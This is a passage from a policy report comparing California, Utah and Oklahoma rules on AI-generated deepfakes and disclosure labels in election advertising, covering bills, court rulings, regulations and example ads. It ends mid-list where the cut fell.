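AB 2839 went much further. It was written by Gail Pellerin, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Elections Committee. It banned deceptive content about candidates for 120 days before an election, and deceptive content about elections officials and voting equipment from 120 days before to 60 days after. Anyone who received the content could sue (California Legislature, *§ 20012*, 2024). Satire was legal only if labeled. A federal district court struck the law down for violating the First Amendment (FPPC lawyers Bainbridge and Norton, *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*, 2026).

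Pellerin had introduced AB 502, a bill to amend the law, in February 2025. The Assembly passed it 75–0 that April, but the Senate shelved it in September and didn't take it up again until June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). The final votes were 30–9 in the Senate and 61–17 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 19, 45 days before the election, and it took effect immediately.

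The text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) covers fakes of candidates for federal, state and local office, fakes of elected officials and elections officials in connection with an election, and false depictions of ballots, polling places and voting machines. The law applies only if the distributor knows that the content is false or recklessly disregards the truth. The content must also look like an authentic record to a reasonable person and be "material" to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election.

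Most of the changes narrow the 2024 law. The ban on fakes of candidates and elected officials now begins 30 days before an election. For fakes of elections officials and voting equipment, the ban lasts until 38 days after the election, so that part was still in force in early December and would end on December 11. People who merely receive a fake can no longer sue. Satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire. However, one change may widen the law. The old version required content about candidates to be likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, but the new one requires only that the content matter to voters.

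Under the new law, AB 502, a label exempts manipulated content only when candidates depict themselves. GovBuddy's summary describes a general exemption for content that discloses its manipulation, but the law's text doesn't include one. A candidate may post a labelled AI video of herself touring a factory she never visited. If she posts a realistic video of her opponent confessing to taking a bribe, the label "This video has been manipulated" doesn't make it legal under AB 502, although it would under the 2019 law.

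AB 502 also exempts content carrying the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", and nothing in that clause requires the content to be satire. A campaign could therefore put those words on the fake confession and claim the exemption. A court might refuse to read the clause that way, but the wording favors the campaign. If the campaign's reading holds, the main ban becomes a requirement to label the content as satire or parody.

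Pellerin's bill also made the label size more practical. The 2024 version, like the 2019 law, required lettering as large as the largest text on the screen, so an ad with a very large headline needed an equally large disclaimer. For video, AB 502 requires the label to be in plain Arial type at least 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less, and shown for the whole video. That is about 43 pixels in a 1920-by-1080 high-definition video.

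As under the 2019 law, enforcement depends on private lawsuits for court orders or damages, and the standard of proof is the same. Broadcasters are exempt when federal law requires them to air a candidate's ad, or when they have given advertisers a policy consistent with the state's rules. Online services are not liable at all.

### The duties on platforms

AB 2655, also by Berman, was the only one of the laws aimed at large online platforms. It required them to block some deceptive election content close to an election, label other content, and give users a way to report it. Candidates, elected officials, elections officials and government lawyers could ask a court to make a platform comply, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024).

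The same federal court struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with a federal statute. The struck-down text remained in the state's published code, for example in the California Legislature's *Elections Code section 20511*, but that doesn't show it is enforceable. California also reuses bill numbers, and the AB 2655 that Newsom signed in July 2026 is a separate law about licensed security guards for candidates and officeholders.

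### The AI label for political committees

AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, is the only one of the three 2024 measures to survive as written. It has been in force since January 1, 2025. Bainbridge and Norton think it escaped a court challenge because it does not ban political speech or make platforms liable, and it covers far less speech than the other two.

Only a political committee has to comply, and only if it "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" the ad, under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 84514*. The committee must add a label in either of two cases:

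- AI created the image, audio or video entirely, and a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic.
- AI altered real media so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way.

The law doesn't cover cosmetic adjustments, color edits, cropping or resizing. It has no pre-election window and doesn't require malice. An early draft exempted satire, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2355* (2024), but the final text does not. Much satire still falls outside the law because nobody would think it authentic.

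The FPPC can seek a court order or impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature's *AB2355*. A violation is not a crime. That maximum is less than 1 percent of what sponsors spent on the average unlabelled AI ad in the Wesleyan Media Project's September count, so a well-funded campaign could treat a single fine as an advertising expense.

By 2026 the FPPC was receiving complaints about campaign ads with AI-altered images and no label. Its staff thought the phrases about a "reasonable person" were open to different readings, so they drafted a regulation to clarify them. Under the FPPC's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), AI media meets the test if it does one of the following:

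- shows an identifiable person saying or doing something the person did not say or do
- realistically depicts something that did not exist or happen as shown
- presents an identifiable person's appearance or voice in a way that differs materially from the unaltered media

Visual media that is "obviously an animation or a cartoon" needs no label.

The commissioners adopted the regulation 4–0 on August 20, after the FPPC lawyer Zachary Norton took them through examples. A small AI change to a candidate's smile needs no label, but changing the signs that supporters hold in a real rally photograph does. Cloned audio in which a candidate admits, "I voted to raise taxes five times", also needs one if the candidate never said it. An AI-generated picture of a generic classroom in a school bond ad needs no label by itself, but one of the State Capitol on fire does if it is presented as a real event.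 Norton added in his slides, *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, that even a change of expression could need a label if it made the candidate look enraged or terrified.

Based on these examples, the bake-sale mailer from the San Diego-area school board race would need a label if a committee sent it and AI made the image, because the image realistically depicts an invented event. The sender's motives would not matter. FPPC chair Adam Silver said the question is how a reasonable person would understand the media in the context of the whole ad, according to the FPPC's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026).

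In an interview for Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2026), Silver explained why the commission had not required a label on every ad that uses AI. He expected the label would then appear on everything and voters would start to ignore it. But he said that too narrow a rule would deprive the public of information and make people lose trust in the FPPC. The regulation is a compromise, so campaigns must make judgments that a blanket rule would not have required.

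### What AB 2355 would require of the Hilton ad

Hilton's campaign committee must comply for "The People vs The Machine" if it commissioned the work from Charles Curran or published it first. Pratt, by contrast, only shared Curran's "Batman" videos, so his committee apparently neither created nor first published them. Curran would have to label those videos only if he qualified as a committee himself.

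Whether the content needs a label is less clear. The video shows Newsom doing something he never did, which fits the regulation's first condition. Unlike the second, that condition doesn't mention realism. But Silver's test is whether the media would mislead a reasonable person about its authenticity, and the machine is plainly a fantasy. The cartoon exemption applies only if the video is obviously animated. A cautious campaign would add the label, since the regulation's literal wording suggests one is required and it costs almost nothing to produce.

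The label would have to read "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," not just "AI-generated." Hilton's video disclosed its use of AI, but it is unclear from news coverage whether it used the required wording.

AB 2355 requires the label to be "clear and conspicuous" but sets no type size or duration of its own. The committee must display or speak the label as required by whichever of six existing sections on campaign-ad disclosures applies. The format therefore varies with the medium, and a mailer made from stills of the video would have to follow different rules from the video itself.

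The two bans would have added little. The 2019 law didn't protect Newsom when the video appeared in July, because its 60-day window had not opened and he was not a candidate in the race. AB 502 did not yet exist. If the campaign had distributed the video again in the last 30 days before the election, AB 502 could have covered the fake Newsom, since it protects elected officials as well as candidates. But Hilton's lawyers would then have had a strong defense, because any reasonable viewer would recognize the video as satire.

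### Enforcement during the 2026 campaign

The FPPC expected AB 2355 to be hard to enforce. In January it asked for $360,000 for the first year, including $100,000 for software to detect AI-generated media, plus an investigator and a half-time lawyer. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimer for Campaign Advertisements*, predicted that investigators would need the original files, not just the ad, to settle most complaints, and that an unusually high share of campaigns would probably refuse to cooperate.

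A second rule that the commission adopted on August 20 addresses this problem. Committees must keep a full copy of every ad. If they gave an AI system a real photograph or recording to work from, they must also keep that file in its original format, with its metadata. Investigators can then compare the ad with its source, which is better evidence than a detection program's estimate. Investigators can't make this comparison when AI generated the media without a source file.

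By the August hearing, the FPPC had received 1,052 campaign and ethics complaints of all kinds and was on course to exceed past election years. Kendall Bonebrake, the chief of enforcement, said that people were using AI to write complaints. The minutes record no penalty under AB 2355. Ethics commission staff in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego generally told the FPPC that they had not yet seen specific problems with AI disclosure.

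Silver said the FPPC can't regulate federal campaigns, so it couldn't require the AI label from a candidate for Congress. AB 502 covers fakes of federal candidates, but only in the last 30 days before an election, and it is enforced only if someone with the right to sue goes to court.

### Paid influencers and AI performers

Berman's bill on paid influencers, AB 1130, also became law on September 19, after passing the Assembly 79–0 and the Senate 40–0 (Nakano, 2026, *Legislative Update*). Under the old rules, the FPPC couldn't fine anyone for omitting the disclosure that California requires on paid political posts. It had to seek a court order, which could take months (Fortune, 2026).

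Under the new law, the influencer and the committee are jointly liable, so the FPPC can collect the whole penalty, up to $5,000 per violation, from either. Committees must also warn influencers about the penalties and identify these payments in their campaign reports, according to CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026). AB 1130 was not an urgency measure, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, after the campaign in which paid posts became a scandal.

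The law applies whether or not a post uses AI. If a committee pays an influencer who then makes and posts a deepfake, the influencer must disclose the payment, but the post might not need an AI label. AB 2355 binds only committees that create or first distribute an ad, so the FPPC would have to show that paying for the post counted as creating or first distributing it.

SB 1050, which Newsom signed on September 16, requires disclosure when ads use AI-generated performers. It appears not to cover campaign ads, because it concerns ads that use such performers "to sell a product or service" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). Even if it did, it would not cover a fake Newsom, because its definition of a "synthetic performer" excludes anyone recognizable as a real person (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*,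 2026).

That leaves invented voters, such as an AI-generated nurse who tells viewers that a ballot measure will close her hospital. She isn't selling a product or imitating anyone. Norton told the commissioners that an unidentifiable AI voice would not by itself require the AB 2355 label, but might if an ad presented it as the voice of an actual person, such as a local business owner. So a campaign would probably need the label if it presented its invented nurse as a real one, but would not need it if it used the same voice for an anonymous narrator.

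## What does Utah require now, and what is proposed for 2027?

Senate Bill 131, Utah's 2024 law on AI in election ads, would require a campaign that put the AI-generated nurse in a video ad to label her even if nobody could mistake her for a real person. Whether the law applies depends on who paid for the ad and how much of its sound or pictures AI produced, not on whether the ad could mislead anyone. Sen. Heidi Balderree, a Republican, thinks labels are not enough and wants to ban realistic AI fakes in the 45 days before an election, starting in 2027.

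### The 2024 disclosure law

Utah passed its law before it had a problem with AI ads. KSL NewsRadio's *Proposed bill to eliminate AI used in political campaign advertisements* (2024) reported that Sen. Wayne Harper, the Republican sponsor of SB 131, was reacting to doctored videos of candidates in other states, including California and Wisconsin. The station said violators might face a felony charge, but the final law made a missing label a civil matter. Gov. Spencer Cox signed the law in March 2024, according to KPCW's *Concerns around AI ramp up as 2024 election approaches* (2024), and it took effect on May 1.

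Under Utah Code's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024), an audio or visual ad needs a label if it meets three conditions:

- A candidate's committee, a political action committee, a political issues committee or a party paid for it, or someone paid for it with a contribution.
- Its purpose is to influence voting for or against a candidate or ballot proposition in Utah.
- It contains images, video or audio "substantially produced" by generative AI.

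The law applies year-round, does not require an intent to deceive and does not exempt satire. A Utah campaign that paid for a video like Steve Hilton's "The People vs The Machine" would have to label it, even if it was obviously fantasy. The campaign would also have to label a television ad with an AI-drawn sunrise behind the candidate's name. California's AB 2355 requires a label on either one only if it would mislead a reasonable person.

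AI-written text needs no label in Utah, so a campaign can have a chatbot write its speeches and fundraising emails without disclosing it. Rep. Ariel Defay, SB 131's House sponsor, also sponsored a 2024 bill whose wording would have covered text and any ad made even partly with AI. That bill died on March 1, 2024, according to the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 329 Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising* (2024).

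The weak point of Utah's law is that it does not define "substantially produced". Suppose a campaign takes a real 30-second recording of an opponent's speech and uses AI to change "I won't raise taxes" to "I will raise taxes". AI has produced about one word of the recording, so the campaign could argue that the ad needs no label, even though an ad with a harmless AI-generated sunrise would need one. California's AB 2355 avoids this result because it also covers real media that AI has substantially altered.

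The wording of the label depends on what AI produced:

| Type of ad | Required words | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Audio ad | "Contains content generated by AI" | Spoken at the beginning and the end |
| Video with AI pictures only | "This video content generated by AI" | On screen during each AI portion |
| AI image | "This image generated by AI" | On the image |
| Video with AI sound only | "This audio content generated by AI" | On screen during each AI portion |
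| AI pictures and AI sound | "This content generated by AI" | On screen during each AI portion |

Written labels must be "legible", but the law sets no minimum size. They need to appear only while the AI material does, so a 30-second ad with five seconds of AI footage needs a label for only those five seconds.

Online ads must also carry provenance data, a record embedded in the file of who made the ad, who edited it and whether they used generative AI. The record must be "tamper-evident", meaning that anyone checking the file can tell if someone has changed the record. Someone can still remove it, and a person who films the ad off a screen gets a copy without it. In June 2025, Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which advises state lawmakers, briefed Utah's Government Operations Interim Committee on other states' laws. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025)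 listed only Colorado and Utah as requiring provenance data.

The law doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Instead, "a person" may sue the ad's creator or sponsor, and the court may impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. That wording appears to let anyone sue, but few people have much reason to, because the law doesn't specify that the person who sues keeps any of the penalty, and it doesn't provide for a court order to stop the ad. It also doesn't specify whether each broadcast is a separate violation. If a whole advertising campaign counts as one violation, a Utah sponsor's maximum penalty would be a fifth of California's maximum for a single violation of AB 2355.

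### Printed ads and HB 504

Rep. Rosalba Dominguez, a Democrat, tried in February 2026 to extend the labels to print. The current law seems to cover only audio and video, because its instruction to display the label "throughout the duration" of the AI portion makes sense only for something that plays. The advocacy group Better Utah, which supported Dominguez's bill, also read the law this way. Someone could still argue that the law already covers mailers, because it applies to "visual" ads without defining the term and one of its labels is for images.

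If the law doesn't cover print, a Utah school board candidate could send a mailer like the one from the San Diego suburb, with its invented bake sale, without mentioning AI. The same image would need a label in a paid online video.

Dominguez's bill, HB 504, would have covered mailers, flyers, newspaper ads, handbills and brochures. Each would have had to state on its face, "This advertisement includes visual content generated by AI" (Utah Legislature, *Political Advertising Modifications*, 2026). The penalty would have stayed the same. The bill would have taken effect on May 6, about seven weeks before the June primary.

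The House Government Operations Committee heard the bill on February 13. Citizen Portal's *Panel holds bill that would require AI disclosure on printed political ads* (2026), an AI-written summary that warns it may contain mistakes, reports that Dominguez worried voters might confuse campaigns whose AI-made designs looked alike. This concern differs from the one about deepfakes, because two campaigns can end up with the same AI-drawn mountains and lettering without misrepresenting anybody.

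Committee members questioned the phrase "substantially produced", which HB 504 would have kept. According to Citizen Portal, they asked how it would apply to design templates and photo filters that use AI in the background. Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, said the definition might cover widely used tools. Rep. Paul Cutler asked who would be responsible if a designer used AI and didn't tell the campaign. Under current law, a person may sue either the designer as the "creator", meaning whoever used AI to generate the content, or the campaign as the "sponsor", meaning whoever paid for it. The law has no exception for a sponsor who didn't know AI was used.

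FastDemocracy's *House Government Operations Committee* (2026), another summary of the hearing, also mentions the complaint about vagueness. Dominguez replied that the bill targeted material explicitly generated by AI. Seth Stewart, a resident who spoke against the bill, said generative AI helps grassroots candidates and that a mandatory label could expose them to costs or stigma. His point is somewhat persuasive for print, since a town council candidate who can't afford a designer may use AI for every flyer.

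The committee voted 10–0, including Fiefia's vote, to hold the bill, with two members absent, according to the Utah Legislature's minutes (2026). The bill never advanced, and LegiScan's *Comments* (2026) lists it as failed on March 6, when the House filed it with the bills that had not passed.

After the bill failed, the Utah Legislature's *Approved Interim Study Items 2026* (2026) assigned the subject in April to the Government Operations Interim Committee, which works between the annual sessions. The committee was to study labels in audio, visual and printed ads, and whether the law should also require disclosure when campaigns use AI to "enhance, alter, mislead". Adding "alter" could settle whether the speech with one changed word would require disclosure.

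### Balderree's ban

The committee took up the subject on August 19, with current Utah law, other states' rules and related court cases on the Utah Legislature's *Agenda* (2026). Balderree brought a one-page outline for a bill. Balderree (2026), in *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, defines a "prohibited political deepfake" as media that meets all of these conditions:

- AI produced it.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it is real.
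- Someone made it without the consent of a person it depicts.
- Its purpose is to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

The ban would prohibit anyone from distributing such a deepfake "knowingly or with reckless disregard" in the 45 days before a nominating convention or a primary, general or special election. If it had been in force in 2026, it would have applied from May 9 until the primary on June 23, from September 19 until the general election on November 3, and in the 45 days before each spring convention.

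Balderree told the Salt Lake City public radio station KUER that she wants to stop people from creating deceitful images "to make people believe that a candidate did or said something" that they didn't. According to KUER's *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026), she does not think the existing disclosure rule is good enough.

She has a reasonable case, given what SB 131 allows. A campaign that labels a fake confession may show it to voters until the polls close, and someone who posts a fake without using campaign money doesn't need to label it. Her ban would apply to everyone and to every kind of media, so it would cover a realistic AI mailer in the last 45 days, but it would not require a label on a milder one.

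Her outline goes further than her stated aim because it doesn't require the depiction to be false. In one Republican video, an AI double of James Talarico reads out remarks that the real Talarico had posted online. A Utah version could meet all four conditions even if every word was accurate, since the candidate didn't consent to the double and the sponsor wanted to hurt his chances. The outline would also cover flattering fakes that influence the result without injuring anyone shown, such as a realistic video of a popular football coach endorsing a candidate the coach has never met.

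It is also unclear whether the ban would cover labelled deepfakes. The outline has no exemption for them, but a reasonable person who reads "This content generated by AI" across a video might not believe the video is real. A bill would have to specify whether courts should judge the whole ad, including the label, or only its picture and sound. If they judged the whole ad, a prominent label could make the deepfake legal, and the ban would work much like a disclosure rule that applied to everyone.

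Satire has no exemption either. The realism condition would protect a cartoonish parody but not a realistic impersonation, even if its maker expected viewers to recognize the joke. News reports have better protection because a station that shows a fake to expose it isn't trying to injure a candidate.

Breaking the ban would be a class B misdemeanor, which in Utah carries up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. Balderree chose it to match the penalty for other campaign-finance violations. The maximum fine is no larger than the current civil penalty, so the main changes would be possible jail time, a criminal record, and enforcement by prosecutors. SB 131, the Utah Legislature's *Information Technology Act Amendments* (2024), also allows judges to treat the use of AI to commit a crime as a reason for a harsher sentence. A bill would need to make clear whether that applies to an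 offense that always involves AI.

### The Texas model

Balderree took her idea from a Texas law. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) explain in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that the law covers only a fabricated video of a real person doing something that never happened. The maker must intend both to deceive and to either injure a candidate or influence the result. The law is therefore much narrower than KUER's description of it as a "total ban" on AI-generated content from candidates in the last 30 days before an election. For example, a Texas candidate can still broadcast an AI-generated image of a sunrise the day before the vote.

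The law isn't limited to candidates and doesn't require the use of AI, so a fake made with ordinary editing software or an actor could violate it. Balderree's outline would not cover such a fake.

| | Utah's current law | Texas law | Balderree's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Those who make or pay for ads funded by campaigns, parties or contributions | Anyone | Anyone |
| Media covered | AI-made audio, images and video | Video, by any method | Any media produced by AI |
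| When it applies | All year | 30 days before an election | 45 days before an election or convention |
| Must the depicted event be false? | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Must the maker intend to deceive? | No | Yes | No, but the fake must look real |
| Does a label make the content legal? | Yes | No | Not stated |

Her outline is broader in most respects than the Texas law it is modeled on. It covers 15 more days, adds nominating conventions and audio, and drops the conditions about falsity and intent to deceive. Adding audio is sensible because the Texas law covers only video, so it does not apply to robocalls in a cloned voice, like the one that imitated President Joe Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

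Dropping the other two conditions is harder to defend, because they tie the Texas law to deception. Balderree could restore them without giving up anything she told KUER she wanted. Powers Gardner and Cleland would go further. Like the researcher Scott Brennen, they think the law should generally not depend on whether someone used AI. By that standard, Balderree's bill should also cover the actor.

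According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), 28 of the 31 states with election deepfake laws, including Utah, rely on disclosure, while Texas, Minnesota and Maryland ban some deepfakes even with a warning. Balderree's bill would move Utah into the smaller group if it applied even to labeled deepfakes.

### The fake Cox confession

During the 2024 race for governor, a video on social media showed Cox admitting to forging signatures. KUER reported that the video was AI-generated and meant to influence the election. Utah candidates can qualify for a primary by collecting voters' signatures, so the fake confession suggested that Cox had cheated to get on the ballot. Cox had signed SB 131 that spring, but whether the law applied to the video depends on who paid for it, which is not publicly known.

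If a rival's committee paid for the video and released it after May 1, 2024, the committee had to label it. Since both the face and the voice were fake, the label had to read "This content generated by AI", and the file needed provenance data. The committee and whoever made the video each risked a civil penalty of up to $1,000 if the label was missing. SB 131 allowed the video, even on Election Day, if it had the label and the data.

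SB 131 did not apply to a video that someone made at home and posted without using a contribution, so the maker did not have to label it, however many people watched.

In either case, Cox could have sued for defamation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a person accused of libel or slander in Utah cannot argue in defense that AI generated the statement. As a public official, Cox would have had to prove actual malice. That shouldn't be difficult against a person who invented the confession, but the case would probably last far longer than the campaign.

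Under Balderree's outline, who paid for the video would not matter. AI produced it, it showed Cox confessing to something serious, and there is no reason to think he consented. Whether the ban applied would then depend on whether a reasonable person would have believed the video and when it was online. For the primary on June 25, 2024, the ban would have begun on May 11. The Texas law's 30 days would have begun on May 26, so a fake posted in mid-May and taken down a week later would have broken only the Utah ban. Anyone could have posted the same video legally in July, when the general election was still months away.

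The ban would also have applied to anyone who shared the video to hurt Cox, knowing it was fake, and they would have committed the same offense as its maker. It's unclear whether it would have covered someone who believed the confession, because the outline doesn't specify what a person must know or recklessly disregard. If they must know or recklessly disregard that the video is fake, someone who honestly believed it would usually not have broken the ban.

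Even a successful prosecution might not have helped Cox before the vote. The outline gives the person depicted no right to sue and no way to get a fake taken down. California's AB 502, by contrast, provides for lawsuits and court orders but no criminal penalty.

### Definitions and the case against a ban

Fiefia told KUER that the lesson of his own AI bill, which failed this year after the White House opposed it, was "that definitions matter". He had made a similar point about HB 504, and it also applies to Balderree's outline. "Produced by artificial intelligence" could mean that AI made the whole video, or that it cleaned up the sound on a real one. The other conditions would keep most innocent uses legal, but a campaign that used AI to sharpen a real but unflattering clip of its opponent could meet all of them, because the clip looks real, the opponent didn't agree to it, and the campaign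 wants to influence the vote.

He also thought it would be "definitely hard" to protect free speech while stopping misinformation. But he did not reject Balderree's goal. He said lawmakers want ads and mailers to be accurate and don't want people using AI to deceive.

Brandon Amacher, who directs the Emerging Tech Policy Program at Utah Valley University, told KUER that an outright ban would be misguided, even though he led a study in which most people could not tell real videos from AI ones. He said AI changes so fast that policy soon goes out of date, and "we can't fight the tide on this". He would rather have lawmakers accept that AI content will be detailed and accurate, and specify which outcomes are "absolutely unacceptable", such as misleading the public about elections.

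That is a strong objection to the total ban that KUER attributed to Texas, but a weaker one to Balderree's plan, which would leave most uses of AI legal and tries to define one unacceptable outcome. Amacher's advice suggests a better definition, based on deception rather than technology. Balderree's bill would come close to that definition if it included the Texas conditions.

KUER's report does not include the committee's response to the outline, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of a draft bill or a vote. Balderree can introduce a bill in the session that begins in January 2027. Fiefia unseated a senator in the June primary and will be in office by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so he could vote on any bill of hers that reaches the Senate.

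## Why has Oklahoma no rule, and what is it considering?

Oklahoma has no AI labeling rule like Utah's and no ban like the one Sen. Heidi Balderree proposes in Utah. Campaigns for state office must disclose who paid for an ad, but not whether AI made it. The legislature passed no bill on the subject in 2026. The state's Ethics Commission, which writes the rules for state campaigns, started work on a labeling rule in June, the month of the primary, but had not adopted one by early December.

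### The ads in the Republican primary

Gov. Kevin Stitt, a Republican, could not run again in 2026. The leading Republicans running to succeed him included Gentner Drummond, the state attorney general, and Mike Mazzei, a former state senator. In May an outside group released an ad that used AI to fabricate a scene of Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump's Democratic opponent in 2016. The ad opens with a fake Clinton on a stage while Trump pouts at a banquet table. A male voice calls Mazzei a "Clinton lover, Trump hater" and accuses him of voting to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Anyone can check the claim about his vote against the legislature's records.

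The group was Make Oklahoma Great Again, a political action committee registered in the state. It also attacked another candidate, Charles McCall, who had run a real ad in which he chopped a banana in half as a threat to anyone "pushing sex changes for kids". The group's version showed a deepfake of McCall with a banana in his pocket, called him "Banana Chuck", and accused him of secretly supporting such procedures.

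In the second quarter of 2026 the group spent $3.8 million on digital and print ads against Mazzei, including about $468,000 on mailers targeted by party registration. The total covers all of these ads, whether or not they used AI. Some attacked his support for an aluminum smelter backed by the United Arab Emirates. The Tulsa Flyer calls the group a dark-money group, meaning the public cannot see who ultimately funds it.

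The group's ads usually showed Drummond as a heroic fighter pilot and never attacked him, which led to accusations that his campaign was behind them. Mazzei's spokesperson, Andrew Speno, called the group "Drummond's SuperPAC". But state records list its spending as independent, which under Oklahoma's rules means no candidate requested it or cooperated in it.

Drummond was a target too. Focal News' *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI Disclosure Rules After Deepfake Attack Ads* (2026), an unsigned article, describes a fake image of him reading from a pink diary with a Biden-Harris sticker on it, but does not say who paid for the image. Other ads called him "America's Wokest RINO" (Republican in name only) as if Trump had said it. In May Drummond sued the School Freedom Fund Oklahoma PAC, the conservative group Club for Growth and Gov. Stitt, alleging that they had worked together on the "RINO"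 ads. Stitt soon became the state's most prominent advocate of regulating AI ads.

Drummond said in a debate that as governor he would work for a law that "bans the manipulation of AI". Mazzei said only that people need to deal with AI "appropriately and respectfully". For *Oklahoma Ethics Commission adding guardrails on artificial intelligence in campaign ads*, Ponca City Now asked candidates about their own practices. "We do not use AI in our ads; we just copy and paste graphics," said Speno of Mazzei's campaign. The campaign of another candidate, Chip Keating, said he had used AI and labeled it voluntarily. A rule limited to AI would not cover an image of a Clinton hug made by copying and pasting.

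### The bills that failed

Lawmakers had at least two approaches before them. Senate Bill 746, by Sen. Ally Seifried, a Republican, would have required disclosure and given candidates a right to sue. House Bill 3299, by Rep. Neil Hays, also a Republican, would have created a crime that was not limited to elections. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *AI Deepfake Bill Clears Criminal Judiciary Committee Unanimously* (2026), it would have banned making and distributing synthetic media that uses a person's name, image, voice or likeness if two conditions were met:

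- The person had not given written consent.
- The maker intended to cause emotional, financial, reputational or physical harm.

Under SB 746, Mazzei could have gone to court himself if the Clinton hug ad had lacked a label. Under HB 3299, a prosecutor could have charged the ad's makers even if they had labeled it. But almost every attack ad is meant to hurt an opponent's reputation, so the intent condition would do little to separate deceptive ads from ordinary negative ones. A court might well have treated the "Banana Chuck" ad like the hug ad, even though "Banana Chuck" parodies McCall's own commercial.

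HB 3299 cleared the House Criminal Judiciary Committee on February 19 with no votes against it. Hays argued for it on the grounds of truth in advertising and each person's basic rights. Neither bill became law. KGOU's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission, political leaders weigh future of AI-generated ads* reported that lawmakers had rejected several bills on AI in campaigns during the session.

It is less clear why HB 3299 did not become law. The bill evidently had support at the start. The timing was poor, because the committee voted about three months before the Clinton ad made the subject urgent, and the session ended in May. President Trump's order discouraging state AI laws may have made some Republicans cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any votes. KGOU suggested a more awkward obstacle for future bills, since the lawmakers who would have to restrict AI ads are also benefiting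 from them.

The Clinton ad also prompted Stitt to threaten a special session. *Oklahoma ethics agency to consider regulating use of AI in political campaigns* (Murphy and Bell, 2026) reports that he first did so in May. In June he told CNN that he was still considering one. He wanted lawmakers to "outlaw deceptive AI-generated political content in Oklahoma elections". In late July he argued for regulation alongside Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, at a meeting of the nation's governors in Oklahoma City. Oklahoma passed no such law before the election. On September 18, *AI in political advertising unregulated in Oklahoma* (Pryor, 2026) reported that campaigns could still use AI in ads without restriction.

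### The Ethics Commission takes it up

Speno said the commission had acted because of the "creepy AI commercial" about Mazzei. Lee Anne Bruce Boone, the commission's executive director, traced the action to complaints that officeholders, campaigns and members of the public had made months earlier about mailers depicting four officeholders, only two of whom were running in 2026.

On April 9 the commissioners discussed gaps in the existing disclosure rules for ads and mailers. They began the AI rulemaking at a special meeting on June 5. The chair, Justin Meek, wanted a rule "as stringent, limiting and prohibitive as possible". Commissioner Adam Weintraub saw nothing positive in generative AI for campaigning and called the Oklahoma examples "malicious". He liked the idea of requiring labels and was curious about Maryland's year-round ban on deceptive election deepfakes.

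The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's staff steered the commissioners toward requiring labels on AI-generated content. The sample language in their *Special Commission Meeting* (2026) slides included five disclosure rules and no ban.

| What would need a label | When | What the label would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Political messages containing synthetic media | No time limit given | The media has been manipulated or altered |
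| Materially deceptive media meant to harm a candidate and deceive voters | 90 days before an election | The media has been manipulated |
| Synthetic media meant to influence an election or raise money | No time limit given | It contains synthetic media |
| Deepfakes impersonating candidates | For candidates who hold no office, only in the 120 days before voting begins | The content did not actually occur |
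| Depictions made without consent and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election | 90 days before an election | The conduct or speech did not actually occur |

The Mazzei ad would probably have needed a label under any of these proposals. A candidate's own ad with an AI-drawn sunrise would need one only under the first and third. Under the fourth, a deepfake of Drummond, who held office, would need a label at any time, while one of Mazzei, who did not, would need a label only in the last 120 days before voting began.

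On August 13 Bruce Boone presented the case for disclosure and a list of open questions. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission also planned to discuss AI with legislators and an advisory group in August and September. On September 10 it considered the constitutional problems. Ramos (2026) reported in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging* that the commissioners had discussed the approach they were likely to take.

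By mid-November the commission had a proposal and a date for a public hearing. On December 4, Focal News described the proposal as a disclosure requirement for candidates and their supporters. *Oklahoma Ethics Commission sets public hearing date for proposed rules changes* (Ramos, 2026) described a new rule "limiting the use of" synthetic media, which could be read as a ban, but a disclosure requirement fits the direction of the earlier meetings better.

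The commission scheduled the hearing for its December 3 meeting. Focal News reported the next day that the commission had not set a date for a final vote and that the public could still comment before it adopted any rules.

### The choices in writing a rule

The first is how to define artificial intelligence. The June slides offered two definitions already in Oklahoma law. One, from a criminal statute, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet goals that humans set. If the commission used only this definition, a mailer might need a label just because software chose which voters received it. The same statute's definition of generative AI is narrower but includes text, so a rule based on that definition could cover a fundraising email written by a chatbot.

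The other comes from a rule of the state's Court of Criminal Appeals on legal filings, which defines generative AI as AI that produces content in response to a user's prompt or query. A campaign could argue that this definition excludes a face-swapping tool that works without a typed prompt. The commission could avoid such disputes by defining the deceptive result instead of the tool, and the slides include the question of whether a rule should cover fakes made with Photoshop.

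The choice of label matters as much. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026) slides from August suggested three versions:

- "This advertisement contains AI-generated content."
- "This image has been digitally altered using artificial intelligence."
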